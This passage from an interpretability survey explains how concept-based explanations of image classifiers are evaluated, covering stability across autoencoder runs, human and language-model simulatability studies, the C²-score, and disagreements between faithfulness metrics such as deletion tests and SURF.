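where $\pi$ is the pairing and all $n$ directions in each dictionary have length 1. If one run returned the toy directions for stripes and body shape and another returned the rotated pair, the stability would be 0.71, even though both runs reproduce every logit.

TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 had an average stability of about 0.5 when only the random seed changed. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the concepts reappearing and half being new, but the average could also be 0.5 if every concept reappeared in a distorted form. In one pair of runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good counterpart, with a best match of 0.58. The archetypal version, which builds its directions from real activations, was about as stable as older methods such as non-negative factorisation.

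*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the instability to the encoder. A standard autoencoder computes all concept scores in a single pass, and these are not the best scores for its dictionary. The errors affect the next update of the dictionary. In one setting with synthetic data, solving for the scores again with the dictionary fixed raised their correlation with the true scores from 0.83 to 0.98.

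Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), drops the encoder and repeats these steps:

1. For each activation, search for non-negative scores that reconstruct it well, with a penalty on their sum so that most are zero.
2. Keep the concepts with non-zero scores and fit those scores again without the penalty, which had made them too small.
3. Update the directions to improve the reconstruction, with a penalty on concepts that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

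Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six autoencoders on two vision and two language models. ConSDL's agreement between seeds, averaged over the four models, was 0.84 for directions and 0.78 for scores. Its lead over the best competitor was at most 2% for directions and 13% for scores. The comparison did not include the archetypal autoencoder. On CLIP, with about 12,000 concepts, some 9,000 of ConSDL's concepts had an average similarity above 0.7 to their counterparts in other runs, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder.

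High agreement might still mean that every run makes the same mistake. On synthetic data with known concepts, Choi and colleagues found that methods with better agreement between seeds also recovered the true concepts better, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for scores. This may not hold for real activations, because the synthetic ones were sparse sums of fixed directions and real ones may not be.

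Their own test of ConSDL's parts shows how agreement can mislead. These are the results on CLIP:

| Version | Agreement on directions | Agreement on scores | Usable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 and plain updates | 0.84 | 0.72 | 25% |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 55% |
| With the similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Full method | 0.78 | 0.66 | 100% |

A concept counts as usable if it is sometimes active and doesn't nearly duplicate another. Duplicates made up much of the dictionary in each of the two versions with the best agreement, and a direction that appears many times in each run is easy to match. When Choi and colleagues removed the duplicates, agreement fell for the version with refitting but stayed high for the full method.

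### A date stamp on a retina

*ConceptSMILE* (July 2026) tests whether irrelevant marks on an image change the explanation. It audits two systems that detect lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina: MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and a vision-language model that answers a fixed prompt. Neither system diagnoses a disease, so the audit covers concept scores but not the concepts' importance for a class.

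The method divides each image into about seven regions and blacks out 50 different combinations of them. It records how each concept score changes, gives more weight to versions that stay close to the original, and fits a surrogate that predicts the change from the missing regions. The regions that matter most to the surrogate form the explanation. The researchers then stamp a date or a hospital logo on the image, repeat the analysis and compare the two sets of regions, $A$ and $B$, by their Jaccard overlap:

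$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two sets of three regions have two in common, their overlap is $2/4 = 0.5$, so changing one region in such a small set lowers the overlap a lot.

The ranges below cover four datasets with ten images each.

| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Vision-language model, date | Vision-language model, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
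| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |

Neither system is more stable overall. Repeating the analysis on an unchanged image barely changed the importance scores (the standard deviation was below 0.02 for every concept), so randomness in the method probably doesn't explain the low overlaps.

The vision-language model's lesion explanations look excellent here, but they did badly on the audit's faithfulness test, which correlates how much of a concept's evidence is blacked out with how much the concept's score changes. On one dataset, ODIR5K, the date stamp left the lesion explanation unchanged, with an overlap of 1.00, but the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. An explanation can therefore be unaffected by a date stamp and still have little to do with lesions.

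### What should have stayed the same?

A program that outputs "stripes" for every photograph has no variance, agrees perfectly between seeds and layers, and is unaffected by stamps. It therefore scores better on stability alone than a faithful explanation. When an edit removes the zebra's stripes, the contributions to the zebra logit go from $(6, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$, and a faithful explanation correctly reflects this. PACE's formula gives this change a value of $6/6.32 \approx 0.95$, against 0 for the constant output.

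The correct explanation can change even when the prediction doesn't. The toy activations $(3, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ both give a zebra logit of 8, but stripes contribute 6 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Using a new seed or new random images leaves the classifier and its input untouched, so any difference in the explanation must come from the explanation method. The effect of changing the input image is harder to interpret. If adding a logo changes the explanation, the network may really have responded to the logo.

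Comparisons need stable explanations. Suppose retraining a classifier lowers the importance score for stripes from 2 to 1.5. If rerunning the method on the old classifier can shift the score by 0.6, we can't tell from this drop whether the classifier changed.

Variation between runs matters less when the goal is to find shortcuts. If one autoencoder out of five learns a concept for the outline of a microscope lens, and removing the outline from photographs lowers the melanoma logit, the shortcut is real even though the concept didn't appear in the other four runs. But because runs vary, a single run without such a concept is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the outline.

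## Can people recognise the concepts and use them?

An explanation that stays the same in every run may still mean nothing to its reader. In studies, people have done well at recognising that a concept's example images look alike, but less well at naming what the images have in common. Results have been mixed on whether the explanation helps people predict the classifier's output for new images.

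### Do the examples belong together?

Researchers usually test whether a concept is coherent by asking people to find the odd one out in a set of images. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which image was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen questions used concepts that ACE had found, and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants got 99% right for the ACE concepts and 97% for the hand-labelled ones, while guessing would give 17%.

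ACE's clusters are clearly coherent, but with scores this close to 100%, the test can't distinguish a good method from a better one. Fel and colleagues used a harder version for CRAFT, with five crops from one class and an intruder from a different concept of the same class. They tested 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople. They also checked whether splitting a concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer made it clearer.

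| Task | Experts | Laypeople | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% | 20% |
| Find the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% | 20% |
| Choose the sub-concept as the better fit for a crop that belongs to both | 76.1% | 75.0% | 50% |

Sub-concepts made the intruder easier to find, but the improvement was statistically significant only for laypeople. The gap between ACE's 99% and CRAFT's 70% is little evidence about which method's concepts are more coherent, because the difficulty depends on how much the intruder differs from the other images. For example, a tyre is easier to spot among basketball jerseys than among hubcaps.

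People can also find the intruder without recognising the intended concept. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a similar test, with 72 people, of a network that learns its concepts during training. In one question, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so a correct answer doesn't show which difference the person noticed.

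### Can people name the concept?

Asking people to name a concept reveals such disagreements. Ghorbani and colleagues first showed 30 people four segments of an ACE concept and four random segments from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. The participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time.

The participants then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These two groups would expect different things from a photograph of someone seen from behind. People can therefore interpret a set of images differently even when nearly all of them find it meaningful.

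The level of agreement also depends on which words the researchers accept as synonyms. *ConEx* describes a study with 58 participants that measures agreement by the average cosine similarity between people's descriptions, so "wheel" and "tyre" can count as nearly the same. Participants describe only the concepts they recognise, so a concept could score well even if just a few people recognised it. The study therefore also records the share of concepts that people find recognisable. In a separate task, participants match a concept highlighted in a photograph to one of five candidates from the same class.

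### Measuring consistency without people

Nobody can run these tests on every latent of a large sparse autoencoder. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) proposed an automatic substitute for the coherence test, the C²-score, which uses DINOv2 to measure whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. The score needs only a concept's strength in each image and a heatmap of where it occurs, so it works for post-hoc methods such as CRAFT, although FaCT's own model is not post-hoc. That model computes its logits from the concepts of sparse autoencoders built into the network.

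The first step is to describe what concept $k$ picks out in image $I$. DINOv2 supplies a feature vector $F_p(I)$ for every pixel $p$, after another network has increased the resolution. The heatmap supplies weights $a_{k,p}(I)$ that add up to 1, and the description is the weighted average

$$e_k(I) = \sum_p a_{k,p}(I)\, F_p(I).$$

The second step compares these descriptions for every pair of different images:

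$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} s_k(I)\, s_k(J)\, \cos\big(e_k(I), e_k(J)\big),$$

where $s_k(I)$ is the concept's strength in image $I$, scaled so that the strengths add up to 1 over all images. The final score averages over all $K$ concepts and subtracts the consistency of a "concept" with random heatmaps:

$$C^2 = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k \text{consistency}_k - \text{consistency}_{\text{random}}.$$

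Suppose a concept is equally strong in three photographs. Two show car wheels and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The third shows a round clock and has a similarity of 0.3 to each wheel. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, so the consistency is $2 \times (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/9 \approx 0.33$. If the third photograph also showed a wheel, with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others, the consistency would be 0.6. The maximum for three such photographs is 0.67, because the sum leaves out each image's similarity to itself. With many images, the maximum approaches 1.

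Subtracting the random score matters most for methods that learn separate concepts for each class. Images of one class resemble each other, so random heatmaps had a consistency of 0.40 within a class but almost zero across all of ImageNet. After the subtraction, a class-specific concept can score at most about 0.6, while a shared concept can score nearly 1. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that FaCT's shared concepts were more consistent than CRAFT's class-specific ones, but CRAFT's lower maximum may explain part of the difference. Dividing each score by its maximum possible value would make the comparison fairer. The difference in maximum scores doesn't affect their comparison of FaCT with single channels of the same kind of network, in which FaCT scored 0.37 and the channels 0.09.

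In the user study, 38 volunteers looked at ten images per concept and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable the concept was. They rated FaCT's concepts well above single channels. For late-layer concepts, every volunteer's ratings correlated positively with the C²-score, and the rank correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. This supports using the score to estimate how interpretable people find a concept, at least in late layers. But the volunteers didn't have to name the concepts, so a high rating doesn't show that they agreed on what a concept meant.

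Adding heatmaps to the images also changed some ratings a lot. It raised the rating of an early-layer concept for upward curves by 2.5 points. The study's instructions give an example of the opposite effect, in which a set of images seems to represent "black" until the heatmap highlights only part of the black area.

### A convincing set of wheels

All the tests so far examine what a concept looks like, not what the classifier does with it. Suppose a classifier's activation has one number for wheels and one for police logos, and the "police van" logit is

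$$0 \times \text{wheels} + 2 \times \text{logo}.$$

An explanation could claim that a classifier recognises police vans by their wheels and show ten pictures of wheels. People would immediately spot any intruder image and agree on the name "wheel", and the C²-score would be high, even if the wheel concept had no effect on the prediction. The explanation would also be easy to believe because police vans do have wheels.

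A removal test would reveal the mistake, because setting the wheel score to zero leaves the logit unchanged. The ACE and CRAFT papers both include removal tests as well as human tests, and neither kind can replace the other.

Asking people to predict the classifier's output can also expose the mistake, but only with the right photographs. Suppose the classifier answers "police van" whenever there is a logo, and a reader expects that answer whenever there are wheels:

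| Photograph | Classifier | Reader's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Police van with its wheels visible | police van | police van |
| Empty street | other | other |
| Police van with its wheels behind a hedge | police van | other |
| Delivery van with its wheels visible | other | police van |

If the test contains only photographs like the first two, the reader is right every time and the explanation looks excellent. If it includes all four kinds, the reader is right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

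### Predicting the classifier

Colin and colleagues designed such a prediction test for heatmaps. Participants study five images with the classifier's predictions and, depending on their group, an explanation of each. They then predict the classifier's output for seven new images without seeing any explanations. After three such rounds, the score is

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}},$$

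where accuracy means agreement with the classifier, even when the classifier is wrong. A utility of 1 means that the explanations didn't help.

Hiding the explanations during the test prevents an explanation that merely repeats the predicted label from earning a perfect score. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the classifier, to check whether people learn more simply because an extra picture holds their attention.

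The three scenarios had about 240 participants each, around 30 per group:

- **Husky or wolf.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. Half of its predictions were wrong, so participants who simply recognised the animals would do no better than guessing.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
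- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and the participants saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions.

Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on ACE and CRAFT:

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
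| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT improved predictions in two of the three scenarios, most of all for huskies and wolves, where average accuracy rose from 62% to 94%. This is good evidence that concepts can reveal a shortcut to people who know nothing about the network. The husky and wolf scenario may be the easiest case, though, because one word, "snow", captures much of the rule.

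For leaves, CRAFT raised accuracy from 75% to 86%, but the best heatmap method reached 85%. The heatmap scores came from an earlier experiment with different participants, so the one-point difference doesn't show that CRAFT is better.

None of the methods helped with the foxes. Accuracy was 60% without explanations, 52% with CRAFT and 47% with ACE. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps fail here because the highlighted parts of the two foxes look alike. CRAFT was supposed to show what the classifier detects in those parts, but it didn't help either. Perhaps its concepts for the two foxes also look alike, or perhaps 15 examples are too few to learn when this classifier makes mistakes.

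Colin and colleagues also compared the heatmaps' utility with their scores on a deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, so the more faithful heatmaps were not more useful. They tested only six methods, none of them concept-based, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an explanation with a good deletion score is helpful.

### How many concepts can people handle?

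Sparsity scores are based on the assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some participants saw ten photographs each and marked which concepts on a list were present. For each of four scene classes, a program added up the weights of the marked concepts and displayed the total. Others saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

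| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, a prediction counts as correct if the class with the highest total matches the classifier's prediction. The researchers chose only photographs whose true concept labels give that class, so a person who marked every concept correctly would score 100%. The fall to about 64% is therefore due entirely to mistakes in recognising concepts. Missing a single concept can change the answer, as removing the zebra's stripes did in the toy classifier.

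People took longer with the concept explanations than with the example images and were only slightly more accurate. The standard deviations were 22 to 30 percentage points, so the difference in accuracy is weak evidence in favour of concepts.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing at most 32 concepts. This limit comes mainly from a second task, in which participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the classifier and chose the one they preferred. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Prediction accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, so the experiment doesn't show a point at which explanations stop working. The researchers note that developers looking for errors might accept longer explanations than these participants did.

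The limit should apply to the number of concepts a person has to read, not to the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder with thousands of latents could stay within the limit if only a few matter for a given prediction, but a reader who wants to understand a whole class may need many more.

### A language model in place of the person

Human studies are slow and expensive, so in *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of people to predict a classifier's outputs. They tested this only on text classifiers, which sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. They gave the language model a description of the task and the important concepts for each class, and in some versions also example texts with the classifier's predictions. The language model then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations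 of those texts.

Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulated person cost about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. PCA ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings, but Poché and colleagues acknowledged having no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

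When the language model was given the real class names, the explanations made no clear difference to its accuracy, which suggested that it was classifying the texts itself. Replacing names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class 0" seemed to prevent this, since the explanations then improved its predictions.

A replication in September 2026 examined both versions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used four newer language models and six text datasets, and broadly reproduced the earlier ranking. With the real class names, three of the four models gained a little from explanations, but several results suggest that they mostly relied on what they already knew:

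- With only the task description and the class names, agreement with the classifier exceeded 70% on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would agree only 50% of the time. Agreement of 70% means that the language model also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors, without having seen any of its predictions.
- Adding examples or explanations left most predictions unchanged.
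- Good and bad concepts could score the same. For the class "dentist", a sparse autoencoder gave the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Simulators with either explanation agreed with the classifier 71.2% of the time on a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons.
- Telling the language model explicitly to imitate another classifier generally lowered its score.

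Despite these results, the simulators may have used the explanations. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helps less.

To test whether hiding the class names is an adequate remedy, the replication added a baseline that uses the classes themselves as concepts. It explains Class 0 with the concept "surgeon", which lets the simulator work out what Class 0 means but doesn't show how the classifier recognises surgeons. This baseline beat every real concept method. Hiding the class names therefore replaces one shortcut with another. Removing them from the explanations as well wouldn't fully help, because a phrase like "operates on patients" also identifies the class.

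Poché and colleagues recommend including this baseline in every such test, using several simulators, choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and adding more texts that the classifier gets wrong. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they would also solve the tasks better without them.

A model that simulates an image classifier would probably have the same problem, since it can recognise a zebra without help and can guess that "stripes" refers to one. The husky and wolf classifier would make a better test. A simulator that recognised every animal correctly would agree with that classifier on only half of its balanced set of photographs, so it would have to learn about the snow to do better.

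## What follows when two measures of one criterion disagree?

Two faithfulness tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders. This happened with multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) and its successor, human-understandable MCD (HU-MCD). HU-MCD scored better on a deletion test, but MCD scored better on SURF once the explanations had enough concepts.

### From directions to subspaces

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, the several directions of a concept together span a subspace such as a plane. "Stripes" could then cover fine stripes, bold stripes and every mixture of the two. The method has three steps:

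1. Collect activations from many positions in images of a class.
2. Write each activation as a weighted sum of as few others as possible, and group the activations that rebuild one another (sparse subspace clustering).
3. Use PCA to find the main directions within each group. These directions span the concept.

MCD doesn't require concepts to be perpendicular. When that requirement was added, accuracy in a deletion test stopped falling after the first removal, which suggests that only one concept per class mattered.

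MCD locates concepts on the coarse grid of a late layer, so its regions look blocky and may not follow an object's outline. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, which changes this step. HU-MCD cuts 400 images per class into segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects and their parts. The classifier processes each segment with the rest of the image masked, and the clustering and PCA then work as in MCD.

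Grobrügge and colleagues tested the result on 41 people. Each question highlighted one region of a photograph and showed five concepts from the same class. Participants chose the concept the region belonged to. They also described in one or two words the concepts they recognised.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts rated recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
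| Recognisable, with a description unique within the question | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could hardly tell them apart. The study may have made this worse by requiring MCD to return at least five concepts per class, since splitting a class further than the method normally does could produce near-duplicates.

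HU-MCD also did best in the deletion test, on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes. Masking its concepts in order of relevance lowered accuracy faster than masking MCD's or ACE's. In the insertion test, it did better than MCD or about as well.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared HU-MCD and MCD on Caltech-101. HU-MCD had smaller SURF errors with five concepts per class, but MCD did better as the number of concepts grew.

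### Do the results conflict?

The deletion test used a single setting for the number of concepts, based on the average number of segments per image. It removed only concepts present in at least 75% of the images, so it probably involved few concepts. HU-MCD also does better on SURF when there are few concepts. The reversal occurs in a range that the deletion test didn't cover, so the two tests don't directly contradict each other.

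The tests also measure different things. The deletion test measures whether the highest-ranked regions of a picture are the ones the prediction depends on. SURF checks whether the stated scores and importances add up to the classifier's logits for the unmasked picture. MCD learns its concepts from whole pictures and HU-MCD from masked segments, which may be why MCD gains more from additional concepts under SURF.

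Large subspaces also lower the SURF error. A concept with ten directions contributes ten scores to the surrogate but still counts as one concept. In the toy classifier, a single concept spanning both numbers would have a SURF error of zero, although it would represent only "the whole zebra". Comparing MCD and HU-MCD with the same total number of directions would show how much of MCD's lead comes from subspace size.

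Two flawed explanations of the toy classifier show how much such tests can disagree. The first doubles every importance. The second has the right importances for "horse" but uses $(1, 2.5)$ for "zebra" instead of $(2, 1)$. The deletion area is computed on the zebra photograph $(3, 2)$, and the SURF errors are averaged over that photograph and the horse photograph $(0, 2)$. Lower values are better on every measure.

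| Explanation | Deletion area | SURF logit error | SURF probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All importances doubled | 6 | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Wrong order for "zebra" | 10 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

The deletion test uses only the order of the concepts, so doubling the importances doesn't change its result. SURF's two errors rank the explanations differently. The logit error is lower for the second explanation, which reproduces both logits of the zebra photograph exactly, while the probability error is lower for the first.

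### An incompletely specified requirement

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, from November 2026, argues that we should expect such disagreements. It writes eight faithfulness measures in one form:

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big].$$

For an explanation $e$, the distribution $\nu$ determines which changed inputs $\omega$ to compare with the original. The function $\ell$ scores how well the classifier's response to each change fits the explanation's claim, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these scores, usually by averaging. Anyone reporting a faithfulness score should therefore state what it compares, under which changes, and with what weights.

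The eight measures fall into three groups. The first tests whether the importances predict how much the classifier's score changes. The second tests whether disturbing the listed features lowers the score. The third tests whether the listed features are enough to keep the score high, or whether the other features can change without affecting it.

Suppose a bird classifier gives a species 6 points if it detects the beak or the tail, and another 2 points if it detects the feet, so the complete bird scores 8.

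| Part named by the explanation | Score with only this part | Score without this part |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6 | 8 |
| Feet | 2 | 6 |

"Beak" scores higher on a test of whether the named part is enough to produce the classifier's prediction, while "feet" scores higher on a test of whether removing the part changes that prediction. Both tests are correct, but the explanation "because of the beak" could mean either that the beak is enough or that removing it changes the prediction.

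Measures might disagree because researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, because they specify one shared idea differently, or because they measure the same quantity with different errors. The paper argues for the second explanation. All eight measures check a claim against the classifier's behaviour, but they differ in which claim they check.

On this view, the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. The paper's main example is the letter a US lender must send stating its principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that divides joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short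 history or the high credit use would remove 4 points. The method divides responsibility sensibly, but the letter doesn't show the applicant which correction would help most.

The paper covers only explanations in terms of input features, but the same questions apply to concepts:

| Choice | HU-MCD's deletion test | SURF's logit error |
|---|---|---|
| Claim being tested | the prediction depends most on the highest-ranked regions | scores times importances add up to the logits |
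| Changes to the image | masks regions, most relevant first | none |
| Weights | every image equally; accuracy plotted against the share of pixels removed | every image and every class equally |

Which column to use depends on the purpose. Someone looking for a shortcut such as a hospital logo may care most about the first claim, while someone checking a chart of contributions needs the second.

### The case for one definition

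Kumar and Ahuja, by contrast, accept only the surrogate-based definition and treat deletion tests as unreliable proxies for it. They see the variety of measures as a lack of consensus that has misled researchers, and they want SURF to become the standard.

The definition behind SURF leaves both the surrogate and the distance open. SURF settles the surrogate through its requirements of simplicity and completeness, but it reports two distances, which can disagree on real networks. On a VGG11, ICE had the largest logit error of six methods (3.58) but the second-smallest probability error (0.616). SURF is therefore also one of several possible ways to complete the definition.

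Their strongest point holds despite this objection. A measure that gives random importances a perfect score cannot test an explanation's claim that stripes count for more than body shape, whatever the explanation is for. It seems best to choose a measure based on the explanation's purpose, but only from those that pass such checks.

### How consistent is a metric?

Some disagreement may simply be noise. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, studied this for heatmaps, with twelve methods, eight faithfulness metrics and five image datasets. For each metric, they ranked the twelve methods separately on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, comes from research on human raters:

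$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ measures how much the rankings actually differ and $D_e$ how much they would differ if the ranks were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance.

Suppose a metric ranks three methods on three images:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
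| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For complete rankings without ties, we can measure the disagreement between two ranks by their squared difference. Comparing the images in pairs gives an average squared difference of 2/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 0 for C, so $D_o \approx 0.44$. Comparing all nine ranks with one another, regardless of method, gives $D_e = 1.5$. Alpha is therefore $1 - 0.44/1.5 \approx 0.70$. If the order were completely reversed on the third image, alpha would fall to $-0.19$.

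On photographs of cars, alpha was 0.61 for a metric that hides the least important regions, but only 0.07 for one that hides the most important. With an alpha of 0.07, the ranking of methods depends almost entirely on the image. Gomez and Mouchère suspected that masked images confuse the classifier because they are unlike its training data, so they retrained it with masked images and a loss function that discourages overconfidence. Alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.36 for the second metric but fell from 0.61 to 0.50 for the first. Retraining also produces a different classifier, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

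A high alpha doesn't show that a metric measures faithfulness, since ranking the methods alphabetically would also give an alpha of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) argues more generally that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

### Do different metrics agree?

Gomez and Mouchère's alpha compares images under one metric. To compare metrics, researchers correlate the scores or rankings that two metrics give the same explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried both kinds of comparison on four heatmap methods and an edge detector. They concluded that the metrics they tested did not measure the same notion of faithfulness.

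More recent results are mixed. *DocXEval* (2026) tested models that read documents and found that five faithfulness metrics ranked methods similarly, while two others correlated with none of the rest. Those two were also unreliable, so their disagreement may reflect noise rather than a different definition of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) scores an explanation by how well a predictor built from it reproduces the model, much as SURF does. Within a single dataset and model, its rankings correlated at 0.45 with those of a metric that perturbs the input.

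The closest comparable study of concept explanations, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), concerns language models. It scored 200 concepts from a small language model with several metrics, after discarding four metrics whose results varied too much between repeated runs or between subsets of the data. On average, the remaining faithfulness metrics correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0 to 0.3 with readability metrics. They seem to measure something in common that is distinct from readability, but they are too different to be interchangeable.

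Partial checks exist for concept explanations of image classifiers, such as SURF's random explanations and the untrained autoencoders used to test TAPAScore. A study like Gomez and Mouchère's would still be useful. It could rank several concept methods on each image and report alpha for every metric.

### Reading a benchmark table

The first step is to check which parts of the explanation affect each score, by imagining a change to one part and asking whether the score would change. A table of scores supports claims only about the parts that can affect them. Renaming a concept from "stripes" to "wheels" changes neither a deletion curve nor a SURF error. Doubling every importance changes the SURF error but not the order of deletion, and shuffling the importances doesn't affect the ICE measure.

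Kumar and Ahuja also tried a second version of ConceptSHAP's measure, training its surrogate to match the logits. With this version, the perfect explanation, random importances and fully random concepts all scored about 6.1% top-1 agreement. Without the random results from the same network, a reader might blame a low score on the explanation.

A method may also have an advantage because its training resembles the test, as with PACE's faithfulness score. HU-MCD is a less obvious case. It uses the same kind of masking to find its concepts and to delete them in the test, whereas MCD learns from unmasked images. HU-MCD's win over MCD is still meaningful, but a test that removes concepts in another way would provide stronger evidence.

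Finally, the ranking should survive a change of network or dataset. These are the positions of six methods under SURF on Caltech-101, for a ResNet-50, a VGG11 and an InceptionV3 in that order:

| Method | Position by logit error | Position by probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| MCD | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 2 |
| ICE | 5, 6, 3 | 3, 2, 3 |
| CRAFT | 3, 3, 5 | 4, 4, 4 |
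| ConceptSHAP | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 5, 5 |
| CDISCO | 6, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6 |

Treated as raters, the three networks agree more closely on the probability error (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.96) than on the logit error (0.68). The sparse autoencoder ranks first throughout, but whether ICE beats CRAFT on logits depends on the network. Some of the logit errors are very close; on the ResNet-50, the four largest lie between 3.19 and 3.40. First place can also change with the task, since MCD had a smaller logit error than the autoencoder on CelebA.

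A ranking can also depend on details of the metric. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared "soft" and "hard" versions of metrics that match explanations to several candidate ground truths. Switching versions changed the best-matching ground truth for one of four explanation methods on a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, and for two on a three-dimensional one.
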